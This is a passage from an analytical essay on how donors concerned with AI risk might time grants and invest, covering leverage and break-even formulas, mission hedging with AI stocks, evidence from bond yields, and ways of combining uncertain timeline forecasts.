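Levin says the multipliers may be "totally wrong". They come from a 2024 staff survey that asked a slightly different question. But the job can be the better choice even if the true factor is well below three. If the whole 15% falls in the two years of study, the job and the degree are equal at a factor of 1.2, and the job is better at anything higher. The factor for the years after 2036 makes no difference, because the person does the same work then either way. Levin's factor covers only how much risk a person can reduce. MacAskill's figures imply a relative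 value of two thirds for the future in 2027, and multiplying Levin's factor by this gives about 2, so the job is still better.

A donor faces a simpler version of this choice. Money that earns 18% a year also grows by 40% in two years, so holding it until 2029 is worthwhile if a dollar then does at least 71% as much good as a dollar now. If a dollar does one and a half times as much good before 2029 as afterwards, giving now is better.

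### The book again, with leverage

Ord's estimate for the book includes only the chance that it comes out too late. He mentions that AI safety work is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of being late, but he doesn't quantify this effect.

The correction is easy to make. Let p be the chance that AI arrives within five years, and L the leverage of those early arrivals compared with later ones. An immediate project that helps whenever AI comes does pL + (1 − p) units of good. A five-year project that is m times as good, but comes too late for the early arrivals, does m(1 − p). The two are equal when

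m = 1 + pL/(1 − p)

The table shows m for Ord's forecast and for a forecast with a 50% chance of arrival within five years. MacAskill's estimates imply a leverage of roughly two thirds for a funder whose money reduces takeover risk equally well at either date. The leverage of 3 is Levin's factor.

| Leverage of early arrival | 20% chance within five years | 50% chance within five years |
|---|---|---|
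| Two thirds | 1.2 times | 1.7 times |
| Equal | 1.25 times | 2 times |
| Three times | 1.75 times | 4 times |

Ord's conclusion holds for projects that really are ten times better than the alternative. For a project that is twice as good, whether it holds depends on the forecast and the leverage, and a donor can't settle that by observing that timelines are uncertain.

The same figures help to distinguish hedging from betting. Suppose some projects help only if AI comes within five years and others only if it comes later, with returns that diminish at η = ½ in each group. Each group's best share of the money is then proportional to (probability × leverage)². If early projects have triple leverage, they should get 36% on Ord's forecast, which gives early arrival a 20% probability. That is a hedge. With the same leverage and even odds of early arrival, they should get 90%, which looks more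 like a bet. Without the extra leverage, they should get only 6% on Ord's forecast. People who accuse each other of betting may therefore agree about leverage and differ only in their forecasts.

### Acting on the 30th percentile

Few people will do this calculation for each decision. As a shortcut, Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution. That was the beginning of 2029 in Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, about a year before his median. In Ord's forecast it is probably around 2033, five years before his median.

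Delaney thinks the case for favouring early dates is only slightly stronger than the case against. Early arrival is more neglected and easier to predict in detail, but many people in the field are early in their careers and will have more influence later. Some considerations can favour either early or late dates, depending on how dangerous a person thinks AI is. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely will expect most of the danger to come from unusually early arrival, and should concentrate on that case. Someone who thinks disaster is very likely may see hope only if AI takes a long time, which is a reason to prepare for late arrival. In Cook and Corlouer's model, money was sometimes saved for late dates for similar reasons.

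The 30th percentile is still a point estimate, so a donor who planned a whole fund around it would run out of money if AI came late. Delaney accepts that in theory people should weigh every date, but wants them to specialise, with staff at AI companies focusing on very early arrival and school pupils on later dates, even if both groups share a forecast. The 30th percentile rule is more useful for judging a single grant than for setting a spending schedule. A donor could ask whether a project would produce its benefits by that date, and require a good reason to fund one that wouldn't.

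### Whether early work keeps its value

In a reply to Ord's essay, Greenblatt raises an objection that would favour early dates even if leverage were equal. Work aimed at early arrival should still be useful, and generally does little harm, if AI comes later, whereas work aimed at late arrival tends to be less useful if AI comes early. Delaney makes the related point that people will have time to change plans if AI development turns out to be slow but may not if it is fast.

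This is convincing for technical research and for skills. A method for monitoring today's models may help with later ones, and the team that built it can move on to the next problem. It is less convincing for work that mainly takes time. A treaty that needs ten years of negotiation won't be ready by 2035 if talks start in 2034, and Delaney makes an exception for community building for the same reason. MacAskill and Taylor likewise say that some work to prepare for AI arriving late has to begin now.

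Work that assumes early AI can also do harm if AI comes late. One reader told Greenblatt that Anthropic and others use the possibility of early arrival to justify pushing AI forward themselves. Ord's example is American export controls on chips, which may slow China for a few years but give it a strong reason to build its own chip industry. By 2035, China could have had 13 years to get good at making chips. Ord also worries that people who warn loudly that AI will come in 2027 will have lost their credibility by the time it does.

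The objection is weaker for donors than for workers. A researcher who spends three years preparing for AI in 2029 can work on something else in the fourth, but a donor who has spent the fund can't redirect the money, and only the grant's results carry over.

The break-even formula can account for this. The 1 in the formula is the share of an immediate project's value that remains if AI comes late, so the table was already calculated as if Greenblatt's objection were entirely right. If only half the value remains, the 1 becomes ½, and on Ord's forecast with triple leverage, a five-year project needs to be 1.25 times as good as an immediate one instead of 1.75. If all the value remains, early and late arrival are equally likely, and leverage is triple, a project more than four times as good is still worth the wait.

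### Errors in the leverage estimates

Leverage estimates also have model error, which is harder to discover than error in a timeline forecast. If AI hasn't arrived by 2030, everyone will know that a forecast of 2028 was wrong. But AI arrives only once, so nobody will observe how much good the same grant would have done if AI had arrived at another time. Donors will therefore have no track record they could use to correct Levin's factor of three or MacAskill and Taylor's ratios.

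A single error can also affect both the probability and the leverage estimate that are multiplied together. A donor who wrongly believes that current methods lead straight to transformative AI will put too much probability on early dates. They will probably also overestimate the leverage of early work, because it looks easier to target when they think they know which companies and techniques matter.

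Averaging the ratio of leverage between early and late dates can give contradictory results. Suppose a donor thinks early dates are equally likely to have three times the leverage of late ones or a third of it. The ratio of early to late leverage then averages 1.67, which favours early dates, but the ratio of late to early leverage also averages 1.67, which favours late dates. The donor can avoid this contradiction by estimating the good done at each date in a fixed unit, such as percentage points of takeover risk weighted by the value of the future, and averaging those amounts before comparing them. This is harder than choosing a multiplier, because the donor has to say how much a grant would achieve at each date.

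## Choosing assets that pay off if AI comes early

A donor who has estimated how much good a dollar would do at each possible date can use those estimates to choose investments as well as grants. Ideally, the fund is largest in the scenarios where a dollar does the most good, and some assets make that more likely.

The idea began with foundations that own shares in companies they oppose. Most foundations either sell such shares or ignore the conflict. In *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, the economist Brigitte Roth Tran (2019) proposed buying more of them, a strategy called mission hedging. A foundation that fights lung cancer, for example, might hold more tobacco shares than an ordinary investor would. The shares rise when more people smoke, so the foundation has more money when there is more to do and less when it needs less.

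In Roth Tran's 2017 working paper, a foundation invests its endowment, a shock then changes both the returns and the amount of harm in the world, and the foundation spends everything on reducing the harm. Moving a dollar from asset k to asset j changes the expected result by

E[U_A]·E[r_j − r_k] + Cov(U_A, r_j − r_k)

where U_A is the good that an extra dollar does and r is an asset's return. The first term is the usual comparison of average returns. The second is the covariance, which is positive if asset j tends to do better than asset k when money is more useful. An investor who only wants to get rich can ignore it.

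Hedging with assets that pay off if AI comes early works only if a dollar does more good when the problem is worse. That is true of an anti-smoking campaign that persuades a fixed share of smokers to quit, because the same budget produces more quitters when there are more smokers. It is less clear for AI, because research that cuts the risk of an AI takeover by a tenth does more good when the risk is high, but does nothing if it needs ten years and AI arrives in three.

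### A case with early and late arrival

*Mission-correlated investing* is the broader term because it also covers assets that pay off when things go well, which a donor may want too. *When to diversify?*, a post from around November 2022, gives the general rule that expected impact equals expected wealth times expected good per dollar, plus the covariance of wealth and good per dollar.

Suppose AI has a 40% chance of arriving early. AI stocks return 3 times the donor's money if AI comes early and 0.8 times if it comes late, for an average of 1.68 times. A broad fund returns 1.68 times in both cases, so a donor who cared only about average wealth would have no preference between the two. A dollar does one unit of good if AI comes late, and the table uses different values for how much good it does if AI comes early.

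| Good per dollar if AI comes early | AI stocks | Broad fund | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.08 | 3.02 | +1.06 |
| 1 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 0 |
| Two thirds | 1.28 | 1.46 | −0.18 |
| Half | 1.08 | 1.34 | −0.26 |

In the top row, AI stocks produce 0.4 × 3 × 3 units of good in the early case and 0.6 × 0.8 × 1 in the late case, for a total of 4.08. The broad fund produces 1.68 × (0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 1), or 3.02. The difference is the covariance between the return on AI stocks and the good each dollar does, and it becomes negative when a dollar does less good in the early case than in the late one.

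So the choice depends on leverage, which few donors have estimated, and the estimates in the previous section differ. AI stocks are the better choice under Levin's factor of three, but the broad fund is better under the two thirds implied by MacAskill's estimates. A donor also has to sell the shares and spend the money before it stops being useful. If there is time to spend only a third of the fund, a leverage of three falls to one and the donor gains nothing by hedging.

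A commenter on *Quick thoughts on investing for transformative AI (TAI)* suggests hedging in the opposite direction. If there seems to be no hope when AI comes early, the commenter argues, a donor should perhaps invest as if a recession or something else will pop the AI bubble and delay transformative AI. That donor would want assets that do well when AI companies do badly.

With two possible arrival dates, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the gap in returns times the gap in good per dollar, where p is the chance of early arrival. At p = 0.95 it is a fifth of its size at p = 0.4, and at p = 1 it is zero. A donor who is certain that AI will arrive in 2028 therefore has nothing to hedge, even though that date is early. Hedging is worthwhile only when the date is uncertain, so a donor who plans around a point estimate would overlook its value.

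The table also assumes that the last dollar does as much good as the first. If returns to spending diminish at η = ½, the donor should usually mix the two assets. The best share in AI stocks is 29% with a leverage of 1.2, 64% with 1.5, and 100% with 2. These shares are much too high for real portfolios, because actual hedges don't follow AI progress nearly as closely as the stocks in this example.

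### Dickens's two studies

Michael Dickens has tried to work out how much hedging makes sense with realistic numbers. His first model extends standard portfolio theory. The donor can hold a well-diversified portfolio, which returns an average of 8% a year with a standard deviation (a measure of volatility) of 18%, and a hedge, which is equally volatile, uncorrelated with the portfolio and returns nothing on average. Dickens assumes that money becomes more useful in direct proportion to the size of the problem.

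The best share for the hedge ranged from 1.7% to 29%, depending on the other inputs. Dickens's overall judgement was 5% to 20% on a risk-adjusted basis, so a more volatile asset gets fewer dollars. Doubling either the hedge's correlation with the problem or the problem's volatility doubles the ideal amount of the hedge. But even the ideal hedge raised expected utility by only 0.01% to 0.3%. A donor with most of a fund in one old holding would do better to diversify first.

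In 2022 Dickens applied this approach to AI. He had to estimate how unpredictable AI progress is and how closely any asset follows it. He used three proxies to estimate the unpredictability: industry revenue, scores on machine learning tests, and forecasts of when AI will arrive. They gave standard deviations between 4% and 20% a year.

Across American industries from 1973 to 2013, the correlation between an industry's revenue and its share prices averaged only about 0.2. An index of semiconductor companies had a correlation of 0.17 with machine learning scores, barely higher than the 0.15 for the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Dickens concluded that a simple basket of AI stocks would have a correlation of 0.3 at best, and a carefully built one perhaps 0.5.

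He then compared AI stocks with a diversified portfolio, assuming that the donor can borrow to invest. A diversified portfolio is less volatile, so the donor can borrow to buy more of it without taking more risk than with AI stocks. Against a portfolio of global stocks and bonds, hedging was worthwhile if AI progress had a volatility of 20% and the correlation was at least 0.25. At a volatility of 10%, hedging needed a correlation of 0.5, and at lower volatilities no plausible correlation was enough. Against the portfolio Dickens prefers, which selects stocks by features such as cheapness and which he expects to earn more, hedging did worse even under optimistic assumptions.

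The method in *When to diversify?* helps explain these results. It treats the covariance between an asset's return and the good done per dollar as an extra return, equal to their correlation times their two volatilities. With a correlation of 0.3 and volatilities of about 14% for AI progress (Dickens's average) and 25% for AI stocks, the extra return is about 1% a year. Borrowing to buy a diversified portfolio might add five percentage points. *When to diversify?* is slightly more favourable to hedging and says a donor focused on AI risk might plausibly hold 20% in AI stocks.

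Dickens was 70% confident that donors to AI safety should not move more money into such a hedge. But he thought that the many donors who can't easily borrow probably should hedge somewhat. His first model had suggested the opposite, mainly because it assumed that the hedge would earn nothing on average. In the second, he expected AI stocks to earn as much as the American market.

He also admitted that he had little basis for his assumption about how AI progress affects the value of money. In an alternative version, the fund keeps growing until AI arrives, so a later arrival leaves the donor with more to spend. No reasonable inputs favoured hedging in that version.

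The correlations are also old. In 2022, AI was a small part of what companies such as Google did, and Anthropic wasn't publicly traded. AI stocks probably follow AI progress more closely now. But the companies building AI also make up much of an ordinary index fund, so a donor who holds one may already own much of the hedge without planning to.

Another objection is that buying AI stocks helps AI companies grow, though the effect is probably small for large listed companies. *When to diversify?* estimates that each dollar invested in an average American listed company increases the company's size by about three cents, and by less for the largest companies. Roth Tran cites a model in which withdrawal by ethical investors makes a polluting firm clean up only if they account for at least 20% of the investment in it. The effect on the donor may be larger, because someone whose fund depends on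 AI shares has a financial reason to avoid supporting a campaign to stop AI development.

Hedging also ties a fund to one cause. Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that hedging is "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and wouldn't suit a university, whose goals are much broader. A donor who might switch from AI to global health in five years has less reason to bet on when AI will arrive.

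### When other donors own the same shares

*When to diversify?* gives most donors simpler advice, which is to hold assets that other donors with the same goals don't. An extra dollar does less good when these donors are all rich, because the best projects already have money, and more when they have all lost money, because good projects go unfunded. The returns on an asset that other donors already hold heavily therefore covary negatively with the good each dollar does. Bankman-Fried's fortune, which was lost in 2022, was a holding of this kind.

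AI shares now play that role, because most of the money that people in the field expect to go to AI safety is in Anthropic stock. Suppose all the other donors' money is in AI stocks like those in the example, and they spend it whether AI comes early or late. They would have 3.75 times as much to give if AI comes early as if it comes late. With η = ½, that divides the relative value of an extra dollar in the early case by the square root of 3.75, or about 1.94.

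Allowing for other donors' gains therefore reduces a leverage of three to about 1.5, and makes a leverage of 1.9 or less a reason to avoid AI stocks altogether. This adjustment matters more than the difference between a good hedge and a mediocre one. It applies most strongly to people who already own Anthropic shares, who could diversify both their own money and the field's by selling some.

The one exception is if AI arrives before the owners of those shares can sell them. Their gains then won't reach any project in time, and a small donor with AI stocks that are easy to sell could be one of the few people with new money to spend.

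### What interest rates show about the date

Hedging can be worthwhile even if AI stocks earn no more than the market. Whether they will earn more depends on what investors already expect, which some economists have tried to infer from bonds instead of shares.

In 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have little reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them more. People who expect AI to kill them have little reason to save either. In the standard model, the real rate is roughly

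r = ρ + γ·g + h

where ρ is impatience, g is expected growth in consumption, γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and h is the yearly chance of an event that makes savings worthless. With γ at 2, one more point of expected growth adds two points to the rate.

Real interest rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, so Chow and his co-authors concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong. A donor who believed the market was wrong could expect to profit from the mispricing.

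Suppose there is a 50% chance that within 30 years AI either kills a bond's owner or makes the owner so rich that the repayment hardly matters. The owner would need about 2.3 percentage points of extra yield a year to make up for that. At a 90% chance, the owner would need about 8.

*AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (Robertson, 2026) reported that 30-year real yields in America were around 3% by August 2026, near their highest in 18 years. If investors would have accepted 1% in a world without AI, the other two percentage points would be consistent with a 45% chance of such an event within 30 years. Yields at this level don't rule out fairly short timelines, though they look too low for Kokotajlo's. They are also only weak evidence for short timelines, because they have risen partly for other reasons.

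Critics doubt that interest rates measure timelines at all. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI mainly brings goods that nobody can buy today, people may save for them, which would lower rates. Greater uncertainty about the future can also make people save more. Others doubt that people who fear extinction stop saving, since they may plan for futures in which they survive.

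By contrast, Caleb Maresca's model in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) implies that households may value wealth for the advantage it will give them once AI arrives, which could push interest rates up well before any breakthrough. If so, low rates are even stronger evidence that most investors weren't expecting a breakthrough.

The best direct test is how bonds react to news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studies bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mostly around releases after which Metaculus forecasters predicted an earlier date for general AI.

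The 2023 argument predicts the opposite. Taken literally, the standard model implies that the average release made investors expect 0.049 points less consumption growth a year, or a 0.098-point lower yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It is hard to see why faster AI progress would do either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations. The gains from AI may go to wealthy people who save most of what they earn, or AI may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. If either is right, yields can fall while investors expect more from AI, and a low yield is weak evidence of when AI will arrive.

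Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, reached a similar result for the natural rate of interest, which is the real interest rate that prevails once temporary disturbances have passed. It has risen by about one percentage point since 2020. In the days around AI news, their four estimates of it fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points, so AI news doesn't explain the rise. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise and news from the central bank explained none, leaving most of it unexplained.

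Both studies stop at the end of 2025, before a year of much faster AI progress, and yields have risen further since. According to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026), the ten-year yield before inflation reached 5.34%, the highest since 2002, and strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through expectations of growth. *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (Yasmin, 2026) reports a similar view from JPMorgan Private Bank. Investors quoted by Robertson put more weight on borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had already sold almost $220 billion of bonds in 2026, twice the total for 2025.

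These are strategists' judgements, and at least one later event resembles the earlier pattern. In mid-October the ten-year yield fell to 5.10% during what Yardeni called an AI scare, even though inflation was higher than expected (*AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*, 2026). Investors clearly react to AI, but a donor can't tell from their reactions when transformative AI will arrive. In a March interview, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

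The fall in yields also means that a donor who had bet against long-term bonds would have tended to lose money around the releases that brought AI closer. When a 30-year yield falls by 0.1 percentage points, a bond that makes a single payment in 30 years gains about 3%. The bet would pay off if early AI raised interest rates, since long-term bonds would then lose value, and a donor could make it without guessing which AI company wins.

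### Whether AI stocks are cheap

The returns of 10 to 100 times that MacAskill and Davidson discuss require AI assets to be badly underpriced. The reader who told Dickens to expect high returns from AI hedge funds argued more specifically that investors in AI, robotics and semiconductors should make about 30 times their money in a decade if those industries grow from about 3% of the world's capital today to nearly all of it after an intelligence explosion.

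Dickens objected to relying on the funds' past returns because everyone else can see them too, so prices should already reflect whatever the funds got right. An investor therefore needs a reason to think the market is still wrong. Dickens pointed to research finding that stocks with unusually good returns over three to five years have tended to do worse than the market afterwards, and that successful mutual funds tend to fall back to average.

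He is right about the track record. The argument from 3% is a better kind of reason because it is about the future, but it relies on confusing the size of an industry with the return to its present owners. If an industry becomes 30 times larger because investors put in 29 times as much new money, the original shareholders may gain little. Much of the growth could also go to companies that don't exist yet.

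High share prices don't show that investors expect AI to transform the economy. Andrews and Farboodi note in an earlier version of *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) that AI companies could become very profitable by replacing workers at slightly lower cost, with little effect on growth. Investors may still be expecting too much. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech's Spending?* (2026) warns that productivity may need to nearly triple for technology companies' trillion-dollar bet on AI to pay off.

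A donor who thinks AI will arrive sooner than investors expect still has a reason to buy AI stocks. In Dickens's 2022 model, with inputs unfavourable to hedging, AI stocks had to beat the market by only one percentage point a year to look better than the global portfolio, but by ten to look better than the portfolio Dickens prefers. Buying them for this reason is ordinary investing, and it makes sense only if the donor's forecast is better than the market's. The bond evidence can't show whether it is, because it doesn't reveal the market's forecast.

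### The wrong date and the wrong companies

An investor in AI can be right about when it arrives and still lose money by owning the wrong companies. In the earlier example, suppose the donor replaces the basket of AI stocks with a single company. If AI comes early, the company is equally likely to return six times the donor's money or nothing, and if AI comes late, it returns 0.8 times, as before. The average return is still 1.68 times the donor's money.

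With a leverage of three and η = ½, the basket produces 2.62 units of good, the broad fund 2.33 and the single company 2.01. The basket is a good hedge, but under the same AI forecast, buying a single company does less good than not hedging at all.

An investment in AI companies may also lose value when the donor most needs money. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the most careful developer will most need money if a less careful company gets ahead, which is when Anthropic's shares are likely to do badly. Buying a basket of many companies, including suppliers of chips and power, reduces this problem but can't remove it, because the company that gets ahead might be a private or Chinese one whose shares the donor can't buy.

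The opposite mistake is to own the right companies but expect AI too early. If AI takes fifteen years instead of five, the eventual winners may still lose most of their value along the way. The borrowing that Robertson describes could lead to such a crash. Matt King, founder of the research firm Satori Insights, expects real yields to keep rising until they stop both the borrowing and the rally in shares.

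Suppose a donor has 100 units in AI stocks and plans to give 15 a year. After the first gift, the shares fall by 70%, leaving 25.5 units, or less than two more years of grants. A donor who sells them at that low price to keep funding projects gains nothing if the shares later rise tenfold.

A donor who had kept three years of grants, 45 units, outside AI stocks would have 57 units left, enough for almost four years. Inflation-linked bonds that mature when the donor needs the cash are a reasonable place for those 45 units while such bonds pay around 3% a year above inflation.

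A crash would probably make the money more useful as well. AI companies would find it harder to pay for new data centres, so AI might arrive later and projects would need support for longer. Other donors would also be poorer. If their giving fell by 70%, an extra dollar would do about 1.8 times as much good at η = ½, but a donor whose whole fund was in AI stocks would have little left to give.

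## When no single distribution can be trusted

The spending rules, leverage estimates and hedges all assume that a given timeline distribution is correct. A donor who doubts the distribution can widen it to allow for model error and then plan as before. Some economists argue that this isn't enough, and that people who don't know which probabilities to use should choose more cautiously than people who do.

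### Correcting for a flawed model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, studied this problem for very unlikely catastrophes, such as a particle collider destroying the Earth. If a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, they argue, that is only the chance if the report's argument is sound. Writing X for the event and A for the argument being sound, the full probability is

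P(X) = P(X | A)·P(A) + P(X | not A)·P(not A)

Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The total chance of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

The same formula applies to AI timelines. Suppose a model gives a 5% chance that transformative AI won't have arrived by 2050. A donor is 80% confident in the model, and would put the chance at 40% if the model is wrong. The corrected figure is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 40%, or 12%.

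Two thirds of that 12% comes from the fallback view, so a donor who reaches 2050 without transformative AI should then give the model only one-third weight. At η = ½ with no investment growth, planned spending is proportional to the square of the survival curve, so the correction increases the amount reserved for 2050 almost sixfold. That amount is still only 1.4% of the first year's spending.

The level of trust in the model and the fallback's chance of no arrival by 2050 are both judgements. Toby Ord's broad forecast could serve as the fallback. A log-normal curve through its median and upper end gives about a one in three chance of no arrival by 2050, which lowers the combined chance from 12% to 11%. Trusting the model at 60% instead of 80% has a larger effect, raising the combined chance from 12% to 19%.

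To help estimate how far to trust an argument, Ord and colleagues split it into a theory, a model and a calculation, and multiply the chances that each is good enough. In the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast, the bug was a calculation error, and the unnoticed assumption that software research would not get harder was a modelling error. If a donor gives the theory a 95% chance of being good enough, the model 88% and the calculation 96%, the chance that all three are good enough is about 80%. That may be too high for a new kind of forecast, since one check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results.

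A flaw could just as easily make the true probability lower. Ord and his co-authors accept this in general, but point out that if the original figure is extremely low, almost any fallback will be higher. For a timeline, this means that a broad fallback usually adds probability at both ends, making arrival next year and arrival after 2050 both more likely.

Eli Lifland's correction was less symmetrical. In the December 2025 post from the AI Futures Project, he moved his median later and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. He had made a similar adjustment in April, and thought the new model needed a smaller one because the team had tested it better. A donor who starts from his adjusted forecast has already allowed for some model error, so they shouldn't apply the full correction again.

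### Combining several forecasters

A donor can use the same method to combine forecasters who disagree. The usual way is the linear pool, which averages their probabilities. If forecaster i has survival curve S_i(t) and gets weight w_i, the combined curve is

S(t) = w₁·S₁(t) + w₂·S₂(t) + …

where the weights add up to one. If the weights are the donor's probabilities that each forecaster is right, this is the curve that the ordinary rules of probability require.

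The alternative is to average dates, for example by taking the midpoint of two medians. *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) notes that averaging all the percentiles gives a sharper distribution than the linear pool. That sharpness can be a disadvantage for a donor. If one forecaster is nearly sure of 2029 and another of 2045, averaging the dates gives near certainty of 2037, which both reject. The linear pool gives even odds of 2029 and 2045, so the donor can plan for both.

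Choosing the weights is harder. Equal weights are a standard benchmark, according to *Multi-objective probabilistic forecast combination for inventory demand* (2026), and the main alternative is to optimise them for some objective. In weather forecasting, researchers usually fit the weights to past forecasts and outcomes, as *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) explains. Nobody can do that for transformative AI, which hasn't arrived yet, so a donor has to rely on judgement or on forecasters' records of predicting nearer milestones.

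The weights matter most for late dates. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would not arrive by October 2070, while Kokotajlo's much narrower forecast implies a chance close to zero. With equal weights, the combined chance is 5%. Cutting Lifland's weight from a half to a quarter lowers it to 2.5%. At η = ½, a donor using this milestone as the deadline would then plan to spend a quarter as much in 2070.

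The linear pool can also produce a distribution that is too wide, even when the forecasts in it are well calibrated, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. The meteorology paper cites a proof that pooling two such forecasts has this effect. *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that the result depends on how many forecasts there are, how overconfident they are and how much they disagree about the date. If the forecasters are overconfident, some widening helps. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) recommends a more flexible formula that can narrow or widen the pool, but setting it properly again requires a record of past outcomes. Without that record, a simple pool with equal weights is a reasonable choice.

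Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg say that a second argument reduces the remaining uncertainty if it is independent of the first. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model with different settings, so pooling their forecasts does little to correct for a flaw in that model. A forecast based on a different method would help more, even if its author has a weaker track record.

### Cook's simulation

The spending model can be wrong too. In November 2022, Tristan Cook added a simulation to the Center on Long-Term Risk model, replacing nearly all its fixed inputs with ranges. The simulation repeatedly drew random inputs, including investment returns that could shrink the fund, to find the spending schedule that did best on average.

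A funder that had to spend the same share of the fund every year did best spending 4 to 6%. A funder that could change the rate once, in 2030, did best spending about 8% a year until then and about 6% afterwards. Those rates are well below the 12% that the original model gave for its middle case, but higher than the 3% or less that funders were spending.

Part of the difference arises because the simulation also let the funder spend money after a warning that AGI was close. Cook thought the best rates would probably have been higher without this. The simulation gave spending after the warning the same diminishing returns as earlier spending, which should avoid the units error Trammell found but makes saving for the last minute more attractive. For the fixed rates, it always split the money equally between research and influence.

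Cook called the results preliminary because they used few samples. With so few, the difference between 4% and 6%, or between 6% and 8%, could be partly due to chance. He also tried letting the rate change every five years, but warned readers not to take that result too seriously. The timelines and the fund size are also out of date, so the figures are no longer a guide to how much to spend.

Drawing inputs at random is still better than setting each one to its median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* notes that median inputs sometimes give a significantly different arrival date from the median of many random runs. But random inputs can't correct a wrong equation, and every run of Cook's simulation had a single funder controlling all the money, which was Trammell's main objection to the model.

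### When people refuse to average

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg described a choice that makes some economists doubt averaging. In one version, an urn holds 40 black balls and 80 that are red or yellow in an unknown mix. Many people would rather bet on black than on red. Many also prefer a bet on "red or yellow" to one on "black or yellow", because they know that "red or yellow" covers exactly 80 balls.

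No set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring black to red implies a belief that black is more likely, while preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" implies a belief that red is. These people seem to dislike not knowing the odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. A doner who hears one expert predict AI in three years and another in twenty may also dislike averaging the two forecasts.

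In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler worked out a decision rule for such people. The decision-maker has a set C of distributions instead of a single one, and scores a plan f by

J(f) = min over P in C of E_P[u(f)]

where u is how good an outcome is. The donor calculates the plan's expected good under every distribution in the set, keeps only the lowest figure, and chooses the plan whose lowest figure is highest. The rule is called maxmin expected utility.

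A donor with a fund of 100 units, facing AI that arrives after 3, 8 or 20 years, might have two forecasts. The fast one gives those dates probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and the slow one gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. No plan does less good when AI comes later, so every plan scores lowest under the fast forecast. A maxmin donor therefore plans as if the fast forecast were certainly right.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a less extreme rule. It scores a plan by

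V(f) = E_μ[φ(E_π[u(f)])]

Here π is one of the possible distributions, and μ is the probability the donor assigns to each being right. The shape of φ represents how much the donor dislikes not knowing which is right. If φ is linear, the rule averages the forecasts. If φ is concave, bad results count for more, and at the extreme the rule becomes maxmin.

Klibanoff and colleagues use the example of a manager who hears different chances of success from different experts and trusts some more than others. The manager might think there is a 20% chance that one expert is the best informed, but treat that 20% more cautiously than a lottery with known 20% odds. Klibanoff and colleagues' rule represents this caution separately from the manager's beliefs, whereas in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule a larger set C could reflect either less knowledge or more caution.

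The table compares the best plan under each rule for a donor who considers the two forecasts equally likely. The middle row uses φ(x) = −(1/α)·e^(−αx) with α = 0.1, which represents moderate caution.

| Rule | Yearly spending, first three years | Good if the fast forecast is right | Good if the slow one is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the forecasts | 15.2 | 18.4 | 32.9 | 25.7 |
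| Smooth rule, α = 0.1 | 20.4 | 19.4 | 31.1 | 25.3 |
| Maxmin | 25.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 23.8 |

Maxmin gains 1.4 units if the fast forecast is right and loses 5 if the slow forecast is right. The smooth rule gets most of that gain with a much smaller loss. But a donor cannot use evidence about AI to choose α, because α reflects the donor's own preferences.

Maxmin's recommendation also depends heavily on which forecasts the donor includes. If the donor adds one that gives a 90% chance of AI within three years and splits the rest equally, the best plan spends 97 of the 100 units in those three years, however little the donor believes that forecast. Whether caution means spending earlier or later also depends on the donor's goal. In Cook and Corlouer's model, influence decays quickly, so a donor who has spent everything early might fear a late arrival more than an early one.

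### One model with unknown flaws

A donor may have only one forecast and no idea how it might be wrong. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) adapts engineering methods to this situation. The decision-maker treats the model as an approximation and looks for a plan that also works if the truth is somewhat different.

The calculation resembles a game against an imaginary opponent who distorts the model's probabilities to make the plan do badly. The opponent pays a penalty that grows with the size of the distortion. If p is the original distribution, q the distorted one and G the good a plan does, the donor chooses the plan with the highest value of

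min over q of { E_q[G] + θ·Σ q·log(q/p) }

The sum is called relative entropy, and it is zero when q and p are identical. A large θ penalizes distortion heavily, so the donor mostly trusts the model. A small θ lets the opponent shift nearly all the probability to the worst date.

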